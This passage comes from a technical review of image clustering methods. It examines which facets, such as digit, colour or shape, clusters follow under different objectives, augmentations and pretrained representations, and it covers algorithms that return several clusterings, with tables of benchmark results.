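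VaDE should therefore favour facets that divide images into distinct types with few intermediate cases. Digit identity fits this description better than stroke width, which varies smoothly and can add to the spread within each cloud. But the objective doesn't refer to digits. If photographs had ten distinct background colours and objects that varied smoothly, the same mixture would suit the backgrounds better, and the reconstruction term would also favour the backgrounds.

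MNIST may be an easy case, since Falck and colleagues suggest that digit identity accounts for more of the variation than any other facet. They also note that the original VaDE needed a complicated training procedure with several pretraining steps. VaDE's results therefore depend on its starting position as well as its mixture.

### Invariance to augmentations

Every balanced partition can maximise the mutual information between items and clusters, so a method that uses this objective needs another source of preference. Hu, Miyato and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training*, obtained one from augmentations. Their method, IMSAT, minimises

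R − λ[H(Y) − H(Y|X)],

where the expression in brackets is the mutual information, λ is its weight, and R measures how much the predicted cluster changes when an augmentation changes the item. In the standard version, the augmentation is a tiny change to the input, chosen to disturb the prediction as much as possible. Clusters can satisfy this penalty only if their boundaries pass through regions with few items.

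Hu and colleagues compared this version with one that uses tiny random changes and one that replaces R with a penalty on large network weights. The table gives the percentage accuracy on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Omniglot (handwritten characters).

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 53.2 | 17.9 | 12.0 |
| DEC | 84.3 | 11.9 | 5.7 |
| Mutual information, weight penalty | 58.5 | 26.8 | 5.8 |
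| IMSAT, random changes | 89.6 | 35.9 | 16.4 |
| IMSAT, most disturbing changes | 98.4 | 57.3 | 24.0 |

The last three rows use the same network design and mutual information term, so the differences between them come mainly from the penalty. The gap between DEC and IMSAT is harder to explain because the two methods also differ in their networks and objectives.

A further experiment on Omniglot changed only the augmentation. IMSAT scored 24.0% with tiny changes, 45.1% with affine distortions, which include rotating, scaling and shifting the character, and 70.0% with both. This is good evidence that the augmentation affects which grouping the network finds, but the test was unusually favourable. The dataset had 20 drawings of each of 100 characters, and Hu and colleagues had made 20 distorted copies of every drawing to reach 40,000 images. They then trained the network to ignore distortions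 from the same function that had produced the copies. The result would have been of little use for sorting the images by size or tilt.

*Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation* (Ji, Henriques and Vedaldi, 2018) introduces IIC, a method that makes a randomly transformed copy of each image and maximises the mutual information between the cluster assignments of the original and the copy. Suppose we use IIC to form two clusters of toy blocks, where half are red and the rest blue, half are cubes, and colour is independent of shape. If every copy is identical to its original, grouping by colour and grouping by shape both score log 2, or 0.69. If one copy in ten switches colour, shape still scores 0.69 but colour drops to 0.37. If each copy is red or blue at random, colour scores zero.

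IMSAT and IIC thus favour facets that the augmentation preserves and suppress those it changes. Ji and colleagues recommend transformations that are likely to leave an image's content intact, such as rotating it, flipping it or changing its contrast or colour saturation. But what counts as content depends on the user, and for someone sorting tomatoes by ripeness it includes colour.

Peng, Desrosiers and Pedersoli (2019), in *Transformation-based Regularization for Information-based Deep Clustering*, describe transformations as a "pseudo ground-truth". Even a common transformation can remove the information needed for the intended grouping. For example, cropping a 6 may leave only its lower loop, which looks like a 0. They compared five types of transformation, including crops, random noise and masks that hide part of the image, and used the same network for all methods on a given dataset.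 This made the comparison fairer than earlier ones, in which IMSAT had started from ready-made features on colour images while IIC had learned directly from the images. On most datasets, they got the best results by using crops, flips and colour changes in IIC's objective and adding IMSAT's penalty for sensitivity to the tiny image changes that most affect the network's output.

Using ready-made features is another way of choosing a facet. Hu and colleagues considered raw pixels unsuitable for clustering STL-10 and CIFAR-10 because colour dominates raw pixels. They instead used the output of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of human-labelled photographs that is also the source of the STL-10 images. With these features, k-means alone scored 85.6% on STL-10. Although the clustering step used no labels, the ImageNet labels had already influenced which images were close together.

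### Agreement with nearest neighbours

In *SCAN*, Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2020) separate learning a representation from clustering it. They argue that when a network does both at once, its clusters easily follow colour, texture or contrast, because early in training it has not yet learned anything more abstract. They note that some earlier methods counter this with a Sobel filter, which reduces an image to its edges before training. SCAN instead works in four steps.

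1. Train a network on a task that needs no labels, usually the contrastive task of recognising augmented versions of the same image.
2. Find each image's 20 nearest neighbours in the resulting representation.
3. Train a clustering network to put each image confidently in the same cluster as its neighbours, while keeping the clusters about equally large.
4. Treat assignments with a probability above 0.99 as labels, and continue training on strongly altered versions of those images.

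The first step therefore determines which facet the clusters follow. SCAN will favour object type if an image's neighbours mostly show the same type of object, and background if they mostly share a background. Van Gansbeke and colleagues expect it to favour object type because a network can hardly tell thousands of images apart by colour alone. This suggests that the representation contains more than colour, but it may still contain colour. Augmentations that change colours probably do more to suppress it.

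They tested three tasks for the first step on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy against the object labels, in per cent.

| Task in the first step | K-means | SCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how far an image has been rotated | 27.1 | 74.3 |
| Tell images apart, older version | 52.0 | 83.5 |
| Tell images apart, SimCLR | 65.9 | 87.6 |

The clustering procedure is the same within each column, so the differences come from the first step. Van Gansbeke and colleagues attribute the rotation task's low scores to its lack of invariance, since a network that predicts rotation has to represent rotated versions of an image differently. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways. Another test shows the effect of neighbours more clearly. When they required agreement only between augmented versions of the same image, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.3%. Adding five neighbours raised it to 79.3%.

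They also used the labels to remove every neighbour of a different class, which brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 close to that of a network trained on labels. The main obstacle was therefore that some neighbours were alike in ways other than their labelled class.

### What one set of labels conceals

All these scores measure agreement with one labelling. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 30.1% for DEC to 61.7% for IIC and 87.6% for SCAN, so methods became much better at grouping by object type, but not necessarily at finding groups in general. A method that sorted the photographs perfectly by background would still have scored poorly. Falck and colleagues call the focus on a single labelled facet an arbitrary and incomplete way to pose the problem.

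Low scores are especially hard to interpret. DEC scored 11.9% on SVHN, less than the 19% a method would get by putting every photograph in one cluster, since 19% of the images show the same digit. DEC's clusters clearly did not follow the digits, but the score would be much the same whether they followed lighting, typeface or nothing of interest. The animal clusters in STL-10 are more informative because Xie and colleagues looked at the images and recognised pose. Accuracy counts grouping by pose as an error, even though a photographer might want those groups.

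Van Gansbeke and colleagues raise a related objection to labels at a fixed level of detail. When they used SCAN to divide ImageNet into 1,000 clusters, the clusters matched 39.9% of the labels. Many of the errors stayed within a broad group, such as confusing two breeds of dog. They argue that there is no single correct way to categorise these images by meaning, and that a person who did not know the official classes would not reproduce them either.

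*VLM4Cluster* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark of 17 methods on 20 datasets, shows how much the level of detail can matter. It uses features from models trained on images and their captions. It defines an effective method as one that reflects the "intrinsic structure of the data" and measures this by agreement with class labels. Two of the datasets, CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100, contain the same photographs with 20 broad labels or 100 narrow ones. The table shows the accuracy of four methods, in per cent.

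| Method | 20 broad labels | 100 narrow labels |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 48.6 | 52.7 |
| TEMI | 58.7 | 66.8 |
| NTK-SC | 52.7 | 68.0 |
| MAGIC | 66.7 | 58.4 |

Of the 17 methods, MAGIC ranks first on the broad labels and tenth on the narrow ones, while NTK-SC goes from fourteenth to first. The best method for a set of photographs can therefore depend on which labels the researchers treat as correct. The number of clusters changes along with the labels, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels.

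NTK-SC and MAGIC are among the methods that use text to guide clustering, often with nouns from the dictionary database WordNet. In *VLM4Cluster*, the best of these methods beat the best image-only method in 33 of 45 comparisons. Most of the datasets have labels that name types of object, animal or place, so nouns carry prior knowledge about the facet on which researchers score the result. If this explained the whole advantage, the advantage should shrink on labels that are not nouns, but the results are too mixed to confirm that explanation. The advantage was small on DTD, a set of textures with labels such as "striped", where the best scores were 60.0% with text and 59.5% without. However, it was also small on CIFAR-100 (68.0% against 66.8%) and larger for human actions (72.2% against 65.5%).

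The benchmark starts from the features of pretrained models, so it leaves out many methods that depend on augmenting images. When clustering starts from such features, much of the preference for one facet over another is already present before the clustering method runs.

Ting, Xu and Zhang (*How to Achieve the Intended Aim of Deep Clustering Now*, 2026) object that evidence for deep clustering comes largely from image datasets. They used small artificial datasets to test a contrastive method and an improved version of DEC that keeps the decoder during clustering. Like k-means, both did poorly on crescent-shaped clusters and on clusters of different sizes or densities. To separate the crescents, DEC's encoder would have to turn each one into a compact group around a centre, but its training doesn't require this.

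Ting and colleagues propose defining each cluster by the distribution its points come from, much as a mixture model does. Methods based on this definition recovered the groups in their artificial datasets. The definition helps with crescent-shaped clusters, but it does not determine which facet to group by, since sorting the toy blocks by colour or by shape satisfies it equally.

### Ten pretrained models on Clevr-4

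To measure a preference between facets, researchers need images with several complete sets of labels. Vaze and colleagues found existing collections unsuitable. Photo collections labelled for many attributes had missing or unreliable labels, or showed people's faces. Benchmarks such as CIFAR-100 offered only coarser and finer versions of the same categories. Vaze and colleagues instead extended CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with only three shapes and two textures. They added seven shapes, eight textures and two colours, and placed between one and ten objects in each scene. All the objects in a scene have the same shape, texture and colour. The four facets (shape, texture, colour and number of objects) each have ten values, so the number of clusters does not indicate which facet the user wants.

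They then took ten pretrained models, computed each model's representation of every scene, and ran k-means with ten clusters. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each clustering against the four sets of labels. "Supervised" means the model learned from human labels.

| Model | Training data | Architecture | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaV | ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 13.1 | 65.5 | 12.1 | 18.9 |
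| MoCo v2 | ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 13.0 | 77.5 | 12.3 | 18.8 |
| Supervised | ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 13.2 | 76.8 | 15.2 | 12.9 |
| Supervised | ImageNet-1K | ConvNeXt-B | 13.4 | 83.5 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| DINO | ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 16.0 | 86.2 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| MAE | ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 64.7 | 13.9 |
| iBOT | ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16 | 14.4 | 85.9 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| CLIP | 400 million captioned images | ViT-B/16 | 12.4 | 78.7 | 12.3 | 17.9 |
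| DINOv2 | 142 million images | ViT-B/14 | 11.6 | 98.1 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Supervised | ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16 | 11.8 | 96.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |

Nine models score highest on shape and one scores highest on colour. Random clusters of equal size would score about 11% on a set of 8,400 scenes, so most of the other scores are close to chance. No model scores above 16% on texture or 19% on count.

DINOv2 has the highest average over the four facets, at only 33.5%. A perfect match with one facet and chance on the other three would give about 34%, and no partition into ten clusters could average much more than 38%. One could reach about 38% by numbering the values of each facet from 0 to 9 and putting each scene in the cluster whose number occurs most often among its four values. The average is a poor measure of a model's quality because these clusters would mix red scenes with scenes of cubes, which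 is not a useful grouping.

A benchmark with one set of labels cannot show that a representation suits some groupings and not others. K-means on DINOv2's representation does no better than chance at grouping Clevr-4 images by colour, but it matches 68% of the labels in a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, about 140 times the rate of guessing. If the bird photographs were the only test, DINOv2 would look like a good choice for clustering images in general.

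*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) recommended comparing the feature biases of different self-supervised methods, and the table allows a few such comparisons. DINO and MAE have the same training images and architecture, so their training methods must explain why DINO favours shape and MAE favours colour. DINO learns to give matching outputs for different crops of an image, even when the crops' colours are changed at random. MAE learns to fill in the pixels of an image after most of them have been hidden, which it cannot do well without keeping track of colour.

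This does not isolate the effect of the colour changes, because DINO and MAE also differ in their cropping, their targets and other parts of training. Like MAE, iBOT learns from partly hidden images, with the same data and architecture, but it predicts another network's representation of the hidden parts instead of their pixels, and it also matches augmented views. It scores 85.9% on shape, so hiding parts of an image is not enough to produce a preference for colour. MAE's preference could come from having to reproduce pixels, from not matching views, or from both.

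The three ResNet-50 models share their data and architecture, and all three favour shape, although two learned from augmentations and one from human labels. DINO and DINOv2 differ in data, patch size and training method, so the rise from 86.2% to 98.1% cannot be attributed to the larger dataset alone.

Vaze and colleagues note that the preference for shape conflicts with a 2018 finding by Geirhos and colleagues that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. Shape may be easier to extract from clean computer-generated objects than from photographs. A representation may still encode a facet on which k-means scores near chance, because k-means groups data by the largest differences and can miss smaller ones. Category-discovery methods that start from these models can recover other facets when given some labels.

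All ten models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to the image encoders of 2025 and 2026. *VLM4Cluster* (2026) does not fill this gap, because it tests newer clustering methods on representations from CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, and uses a single facet for each dataset.

### Changing the augmentation

Experiments that change one augmentation at a time can test the role of augmentations more directly than a comparison of DINO and MAE. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trained MoCo, a contrastive model, on about 125,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes, then froze the representation and trained two linear classifiers on it. One classifier predicted which of four orientations a photograph was in, and the other predicted which object it showed. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

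| Training | Orientation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentations | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| Random rotations added | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| Rotations added, same angle for both views | 45.5 | 78.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues' method, with rotations | 65.2 | 80.2 |

Adding rotations removed much of the information about orientation but little about objects. Some orientation information remained, since the score for predicting orientation was still above the 25% expected from guessing.

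In the third row, both versions of a photograph always had the same angle, so nothing in the training required the network to ignore orientation, but accuracy recovered by only 2.2 points. This casts doubt on the obvious explanation, that the network learned to ignore orientation because it had to match differently rotated versions of a photograph. Xiao and colleagues conclude that changing the mix of training images cannot easily undo the bias an augmentation introduces. Another reading is that most of the loss came from showing the network rotated photographs at all, or from training that did not strongly favor recording the angle.

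Their own method provides such a reason by giving the network several outputs, each of which must ignore every augmentation except one. The output sensitive to rotation treats two versions of the same photograph at different angles as different images, which can be distinguished only by their angle. The network identifies orientation more accurately than the standard model, even though its training includes rotated photographs.

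Xiao and colleagues also trained a model with separate outputs sensitive to colour, rotation and texture, plus one that ignores all three. Adding the colour-sensitive output to the one that ignores all three raised accuracy on 1,010 species of animals and plants from 38.5% to 42.9%, but on the 100 ImageNet classes only from 78.5% to 79.7%. This fits the idea that colour matters more for telling species apart than for recognising objects. However, the rotation-sensitive and texture-sensitive outputs also improved both scores, so some of the gain may come from giving the classifier more inputs.

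That explanation fails for photographs damaged by noise, blur or bad weather. Adding the texture-sensitive output lowered accuracy on them from 48.0% to 44.1%, while adding the rotation-sensitive output raised it from 48.0% to 52.6%, even though both outputs add the same quantity of numbers. The classifier relies heavily on texture when it can, and this damage changes texture. Whether an attribute is worth keeping therefore depends on the images as well as the categories.

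This reliance on texture does not contradict the near-chance texture scores on Clevr-4, because a classifier trained with labels can pick out small differences that k-means misses. The drop in orientation accuracy also does not show how a clustering would change, since k-means might not have grouped the photographs by orientation even before the rotations.

The Omniglot experiment scored clusterings, but against only one facet. A more direct test would be to train the same network with and without recolouring, run k-means on Clevr-4 each time, and compare the scores for colour and shape.

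## Experiments with algorithms that return several clusterings

Some algorithms return several partitions of the same data, and the user chooses among them after seeing them. A method that returns a single partition shows the user only the facet that its training favours. Some of the algorithms that return several partitions produce many and then sort them, others find one and then look for a different one, and others learn several at once.

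### Sorting many partitions into groups

Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed meta clustering in 2006. The method runs k-means many times from different starting positions, each time multiplying the features by random factors. It then measures how similar the partitions are and clusters them, so the user can look at one example from each group instead of hundreds of near-copies.

The four parcels are at (±2, ±1), with weight on the horizontal axis and length on the vertical. Before each run, we multiply all the weights by one random number between 0 and 1 and all the lengths by another. If k-means always finds the partition with the smallest sum of squared distances to the cluster means, it separates light parcels from heavy ones in about three quarters of the runs, and short from long in the rest. We can compare two partitions by counting the pairs of parcels that both put together or both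 keep apart. Two light/heavy partitions agree on all six pairs, but a light/heavy and a short/long partition agree on only two. The partitions therefore form two groups, and the user sees both ways of sorting the parcels.

Ensemble clustering also starts with many partitions, but it merges them into one. Zimek (2015) explains in *The Blind Men and the Elephant* that merging should cancel out the partitions' errors because the errors differ from one partition to another. A majority vote on each pair of parcels would return the light/heavy grouping and discard the short/long one as an error. Zimek suggests that ensembles should perhaps merge only partitions that are already similar.

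Random factors work for the parcels because each facet has its own feature. They are unlikely to separate digit from stroke width in MNIST, where both facets affect the same pixels.

### Looking for a different clustering

Zimek quotes a remark by David Gondek and Thomas Hofmann that users often cannot describe what they are looking for but can say what does not interest them. Alternative clustering relies on this. It takes a clustering C₁ that the user already has and looks for another, C, that is good but different. A simple way to do this is to minimise

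cost(C) + λ × overlap(C, C₁),

where the cost is the k-means cost, the overlap is the number of pairs of items that share a cluster in both partitions, and λ determines how much the difference matters. MNMF, one of the methods that Yao and Hu (2024) review in *Dual-disentangled Deep Multiple Clustering*, has a similar penalty, which multiplies two tables of similarities entry by entry and adds up the results.

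For the parcels, with light/heavy as C₁, the totals are as follows.

| Grouping | Cost | Overlap | Total, λ = 3 | Total, λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light / heavy | 4 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Short / long | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Opposite corners | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| One against three | 13.3 | 1 | 16.3 | 21.3 |

With λ = 3, the search returns the clustering the user already has. Once λ exceeds 6, it returns the short/long grouping. Pairing opposite corners is just as different from C₁, but the search never returns that pairing because its cost is higher.

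COALA, which Eric Bae and James Bailey published in 2006, makes a similar trade-off while building clusters by repeated merging. It favors merges that keep apart every pair of objects that share a cluster in C₁. At each step, it finds the two closest clusters and the two closest clusters that it can merge while keeping all such pairs apart. It merges the second two unless the ratio of the first distance to the second is below a threshold that the user sets. For the parcels, the closest merge joins two light or two heavy parcels at distance 2, and the closest permitted one joins two short or two long parcels at distance 4. The ratio is 0.5, so a threshold of 0.4 produces the short/long grouping and 0.6 reproduces the light/heavy one.

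Orthogonal projection, from a 2007 paper by Ying Cui, Xiaoli Fern and Jennifer Dy, changes the data instead of the objective. It clusters the data, finds the directions along which the cluster means differ, removes those directions and clusters what remains. The means of the light and heavy parcels differ only in weight, so removing weight leaves only length, and k-means then separates short parcels from long ones. The user doesn't have to choose λ, but the method can only remove straight directions in feature space.

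Requiring a clustering to differ from a known one still leaves many candidates. Of the 35 ways to divide the eight toy blocks into two groups of four, 18 put two red and two blue blocks in each group. All 18 are independent of the colour clustering and overlap with it as little as possible, but only one sorts the blocks by shape. The cost function has to single out that one, so the choice of distance matters as much for finding a second clustering as it did for the first.

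### Several clusterings from one network

Deep methods usually learn several representations and cluster each one. In *Clustering High-dimensional Data*, Plant, Bauer and Böhm (2026) describe two related methods from their group. ACe/DeC divides an autoencoder's code into a part that contains the clusters and a part for all other variation. This improved the clustering and confined the cluster information to very few dimensions. ENRC learns several clusterings, each with its own representation. The group worked with archaeologists to develop a classification system for early medieval glass beads using ENRC.

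The same group's DeepECT returns a tree of clusters. On photographs of four types of German traffic sign, the level with four clusters reached an NMI of 0.80, compared with 0.28 for k-means on the pixels and 0.58 for DEC. Levels above and below it separate signs with bright backgrounds from those with dark ones, and separate photographs by lighting. However, the partitions are nested, so each cluster must lie entirely within one cluster of the level above.

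Other methods encourage differences between representations in other ways. iMClusts gives an autoencoder several attention heads, each of which can emphasise different parts of the input. AugDMC trains each representation with different augmentations, so that each one ignores different attributes. Yao and Hu's own method, DDMC, combines augmentations with an explicit penalty on similarity:

1. Draw K sets of augmentations, such as rotations, crops and colour changes, and apply each set to all the images.
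2. Blend each altered image with the original in proportions that the training adjusts.
3. Choose the proportions to make the K versions of the dataset as independent as possible. The penalty multiplies the similarity of two images in one version by their similarity in another (both measured relative to the average) and adds up the products over all pairs.
4. Train a variational autoencoder to represent each version, and assign the images to clusters with a k-means objective.
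5. Alternate between improving the representations and the assignments until fewer than 0.05% of the assignments change.

Yao and Hu compared each of DDMC's clusterings with every set of labels. The table gives the NMI for datasets with two facets, A and B.

| Dataset | Facets A and B | First clustering: A | First clustering: B | Second clustering: A | Second clustering: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
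| Stick figures | Upper body, lower body | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of MNIST digits | Left digit, right digit | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Four household objects | Shape, colour | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Fruit360 | Colour, species | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Fruit | Colour, species | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Playing cards | Rank, suit | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The first three rows show an almost complete separation of the facets. These datasets are simple, and in the first two each facet occupies its own part of the picture. The perfect score on 10,000 pairs of digits is still surprising, since IMSAT misplaced 1.6% of single digits. The results are much weaker for fruit and playing cards. In the Fruit dataset, the clustering that counts as "species" in the main comparison follows colour far more closely than species, so the user gets nearly the same grouping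 twice.

Yao and Hu had criticised earlier methods for assuming that different representations lead to different clusterings. The Fruit result suggests that DDMC has not fully solved the problem of duplicate clusterings. Its main comparison also hides duplicates, because it gives each facet the score of the clustering that matches it best.

Augmentations also help little with facets that depend on small details. On 640 photographs of faces, AugDMC scored 0.59 for the person's identity but only 0.02 for emotion and 0.10 for whether the person wore glasses. DDMC raised the emotion and glasses scores to 0.17 and 0.23, which are still low. *Universal Guideline-Driven Image Clustering via a Hybrid LLM Agent* (2026) also objects that both methods need retraining for each new dataset or set of criteria.

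### The multi-facet clustering variational autoencoder

Falck and colleagues designed a variational autoencoder to return both digit and stroke style. It has a separate code for each facet, z₁ to z_J, and each code has its own Gaussian mixture. The model generates an image x as VaDE does, except that it draws a cluster cⱼ and a code zⱼ for every facet j, then passes all the codes through one decoder.

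In symbols,

p(x, z, c) = p(x | z₁, …, z_J) × ∏ⱼ p(zⱼ | cⱼ) p(cⱼ).

The product makes the facets independent before the model receives an image, so knowing the style cluster doesn't help predict the digit cluster. This encourages the codes to store different attributes, since storing the digit in both would make them depend on each other.

To cluster an image, the encoder computes the image's codes, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each cluster within each facet. Falck and colleagues proved that if the encoder treats the codes as independent given the image, the best joint assignment is the product of the separate ones, so the model never has to list the combinations of clusters. With three facets of ten values each, it needs 30 clusters, whereas a single partition would need 1,000. The researchers gave the model more clusters than there are values, because this often worked better.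 They used 25 for each facet of MNIST, and 200 and 50 for the two facets of the house numbers in SVHN, which makes 250 clusters for SVHN instead of 10,000 combinations.

The model relies on a ladder architecture to determine which code stores which attribute, because the independent mixtures do not determine this. In this architecture, the codes branch off from one encoder at different depths. For MNIST, the shallow code z₁ comes after one layer of 500 units, and the deep code z₂ after a further layer of 2,000. The decoder mirrors this structure, so z₂ passes through more layers than z₁ to produce an image. The designers expected attributes at different levels of abstraction to suit different depths.

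The codes also enter the training one at a time. The model first learns with the deepest code alone, then gradually adds the next. The training maximises

reconstruction − Σⱼ αⱼ × (penalty on zⱼ + penalty on cⱼ),

where the penalties keep the codes and clusters close to their mixtures. The factor αⱼ rises from 0 to 1 as facet j enters, over 15,000 batches of images for MNIST, and it also controls how much of zⱼ reaches the decoder. By the time the shallow code contributes, the deep one already stores something, and the shallow code can improve the reconstruction most by storing what is missing.

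When all the codes came from the same depth, accuracy on MNIST varied widely between runs, and the researchers had to pick one good example from more than 100 attempts. The ladder alone helped, but results were stable only when it was combined with gradual training.

### Tests of the multi-facet model

Falck and colleagues tested the separation by training a small classifier to predict a known label from one code at a time. They used MNIST, SVHN and two versions of 3DShapes, a set of computer-generated rooms, each containing one object. Version A varies the colour of the floor, and version B varies the colour of the wall. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

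| Dataset | Label | Shallow code z₁ | Deep code z₂ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digit | 17.34 | 94.95 | 95.27 |
| SVHN | Digit | 69.46 | 22.30 | 70.39 |
| 3DShapes A | Object shape | 95.00 | 32.43 | 95.18 |
| 3DShapes A | Floor colour | 20.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 3DShapes B | Object shape | 98.26 | 24.41 | 98.19 |
| 3DShapes B | Wall colour | 73.40 | 100.00 | 99.97 |

On MNIST, the deep code contains nearly all the information about the digit, while a classifier given the shallow code is little more accurate than the 11% it would get by always guessing the most common digit. The separation is incomplete in version B of 3DShapes. From the code that contains the object's shape, a classifier can also identify which of the ten wall colours is present 73.40% of the time, even though another code already predicts wall colour perfectly.

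MNIST has no style labels, so the claim that the shallow code follows stroke width is based on visual inspection of its clusters, which separate bold digits from thin ones. The measurements in *Morpho-MNIST* would allow a numerical test.

In another test, the researchers swapped codes between two images, such as the style codes of two digits in different styles, and decoded the results. On MNIST and 3DShapes, most of the new images kept their digit or shape and took on the other image's style or background colour. The swap worked less well on SVHN, where, for example, combining a white digit with a white background produced visible errors, perhaps because such house numbers are rare.

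Over ten runs, the clustering accuracy of the facet that follows the digit averaged 92.02% on MNIST and 56.25% on SVHN. The researchers' reruns of VaDE reached at most 92.65% and 30.80%, while IMSAT scored higher than the multi-facet model on both datasets. These comparisons need care because, to score the extra clusters, the researchers assigned each cluster to its most common class instead of matching clusters to classes one to one. A clustering that split every digit into equal bold and thin groups would score 100% under this rule and 50% under one-to-one matching. Falck and colleagues stress that label accuracy was not their aim, and that the best multi-facet clustering need not have the highest score.

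### Facets that the algorithm counts for itself

All the tests of the multi-facet model used two facets, and its designers leave three or more to future work. Someone exploring unfamiliar data would not know which number to choose, and a wrong choice can harm the results. When Yao and Hu increased the number of representations in DDMC from two to six, it did worse on both fruit datasets.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Superstructures in Variational Autoencoders for Deep Multidimensional Clustering*, let the data help to determine the number. In their latent tree model, each facet is a hidden variable whose values are clusters, and it governs some of the numbers in the autoencoder's code. A tree connects the facets and allows them to depend on one another. During training, the program repeatedly tries small changes, such as adding a facet, removing a cluster or moving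 part of the code from one facet to another. It keeps a change if it raises the score

log-likelihood − (d/2) log N,

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and N the number of items. With 60,000 images, each extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by at least 5.5 to be worth keeping.

The model recovered both facets of an artificial dataset in which two independent groupings determined 100 observed values. It also found two facets in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but these were far from independent. Li and colleagues measured the normalized mutual information (NMI) between each facet and the digit labels, and between the two facets.

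| | Digit labels | Facet 1 | Facet 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facet 1 | 0.825 | 1 | 0.682 |
| Facet 2 | 0.574 | 0.682 | 1 |

Facet 1 follows the digits closely. Li and colleagues describe facet 2 as "shape and pose", because it groups upright 4s with upright 9s, and tilted 4s with tilted 7s and 9s. Falck and colleagues object that both facets learn the digit class. The scores support this objection, since a clustering by slant alone would score near zero if slant were independent of the digit. But facet 2 also contains some information about pose. When Li and colleagues kept the digit cluster fixed and changed the cluster in facet 2, the model drew the same digit upright, tilted left or tilted right.

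Even with the search, the user still influences the number of facets. With a code of ten numbers, the model usually found only one facet, and the researchers increased the code to 20 numbers for the experiment that found two. The model's reported accuracy of 86.32% on MNIST comes from the smaller code, so it does not measure how well the model clusters digits while also separating a second facet.

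On STL-10, the model found four facets. In the first, each cluster contained one type of object or animal. The example clusters showed cars from the side in the first and third facets and from the front in the second. Li and colleagues found it hard to say precisely how the facets differed. For the last two, they said only that images in the same cluster had a similar "overall feel". A higher likelihood suggests that a facet reflects some regularity in the data, but it does not make the facet useful for any particular purpose.

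### Correlated attributes

Li and colleagues let their facets depend on one another because real attributes often do. They give the example of students' social and academic skills, which tend to go together. Their models fit the data less well when they removed the connections between facets.

A method that maximizes the difference between clusterings can miss a facet that is correlated with another. Suppose the eight toy blocks are three red cubes, one red ball, one blue cube and three blue balls. Sorting by shape then gives one group of three red blocks and one blue, and another of one red and three blue. Six pairs of blocks share a group under both colour and shape, but only four pairs share a group under both colour and a partition that splits each colour evenly. A search for the partition least like the colour grouping would therefore reject shape and return an even split, which few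 people would want.

The same problem may have contributed to DDMC's results on fruit, because species and colour are related (bananas are usually yellow). Reducing the penalty on similarity would help retain a correlated facet, but it would also allow near-copies of the first clustering, as in the latent tree model. Zimek describes this as a balance between how much the clusters may overlap and how different the concepts should be. The right balance depends on how strongly the user's facets are related, which the user may not know before seeing them.

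### How the design chooses the facets

Independence alone cannot identify the factors behind the data, so each of these methods needs some other basis for choosing one set of facets. Falck and colleagues intended depth to provide it, but their table shows that the same depth does not capture the same kind of facet in every dataset. The digit is in the deep code on MNIST but in the shallow one on SVHN, and on 3DShapes the deep code contains the colour of the floor or wall.

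The size of the codes may explain part of this. On 3DShapes, the deep code had only two numbers and trained first. A floor or wall covers many pixels, so its colour is probably the most useful thing that two numbers can store. The object's shape was then left for the shallow code, which had 20 numbers. The researchers found that good separation required the size of the code for style or colour to be in a narrow range, around five numbers for MNIST and two for 3DShapes. They chose such settings by looking at the clusters and, where labels existed, at the accuracy. The final training used no labels, but people who already knew which facets they hoped to see had helped choose the design.

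Falck and colleagues acknowledge that no known measure can identify good settings during training. One defence of their approach is that every clustering method has an inductive bias, and users are more likely to find a useful clustering if they receive two instead of one. Wang and colleagues reply that a method can return diverse partitions without returning the one the user wants. Much recent work therefore asks the user to name the criterion.

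### Criteria proposed by a language model

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) present X-Cluster in *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language*. They argue that existing multiple-clustering methods reflect the biases of the model and its settings more than the meaning of the images. X-Cluster works through text, needs no training, and does not require the user to specify a criterion or the number of facets.

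1. A model that accepts images writes a detailed caption for each one.
2. A language model reads all the captions together and proposes criteria, such as activity or location.
3. For each criterion, the program describes the relevant content of every image, names the clusters and assigns the images to them.
4. It repeats the grouping at three levels of detail. Under location, for example, an image may belong to "outdoor", "recreation" and "tennis court".

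The researchers also tried replacing the captions with ten tags per image, or showing a model 64 images at a time in a grid. To test whether a system can find criteria on its own, they labelled two collections of photographs by four facets each. The first is labelled with 64 activities, 19 locations, 20 moods and six times of day, and the second with 101 types of food, 15 cuisines, five courses and four diets. The facets have very different numbers of clusters and are often related. For example, a cuisine limits the likely dishes. This makes them closer to ordinary data than the facets of Clevr-4, which are independent.

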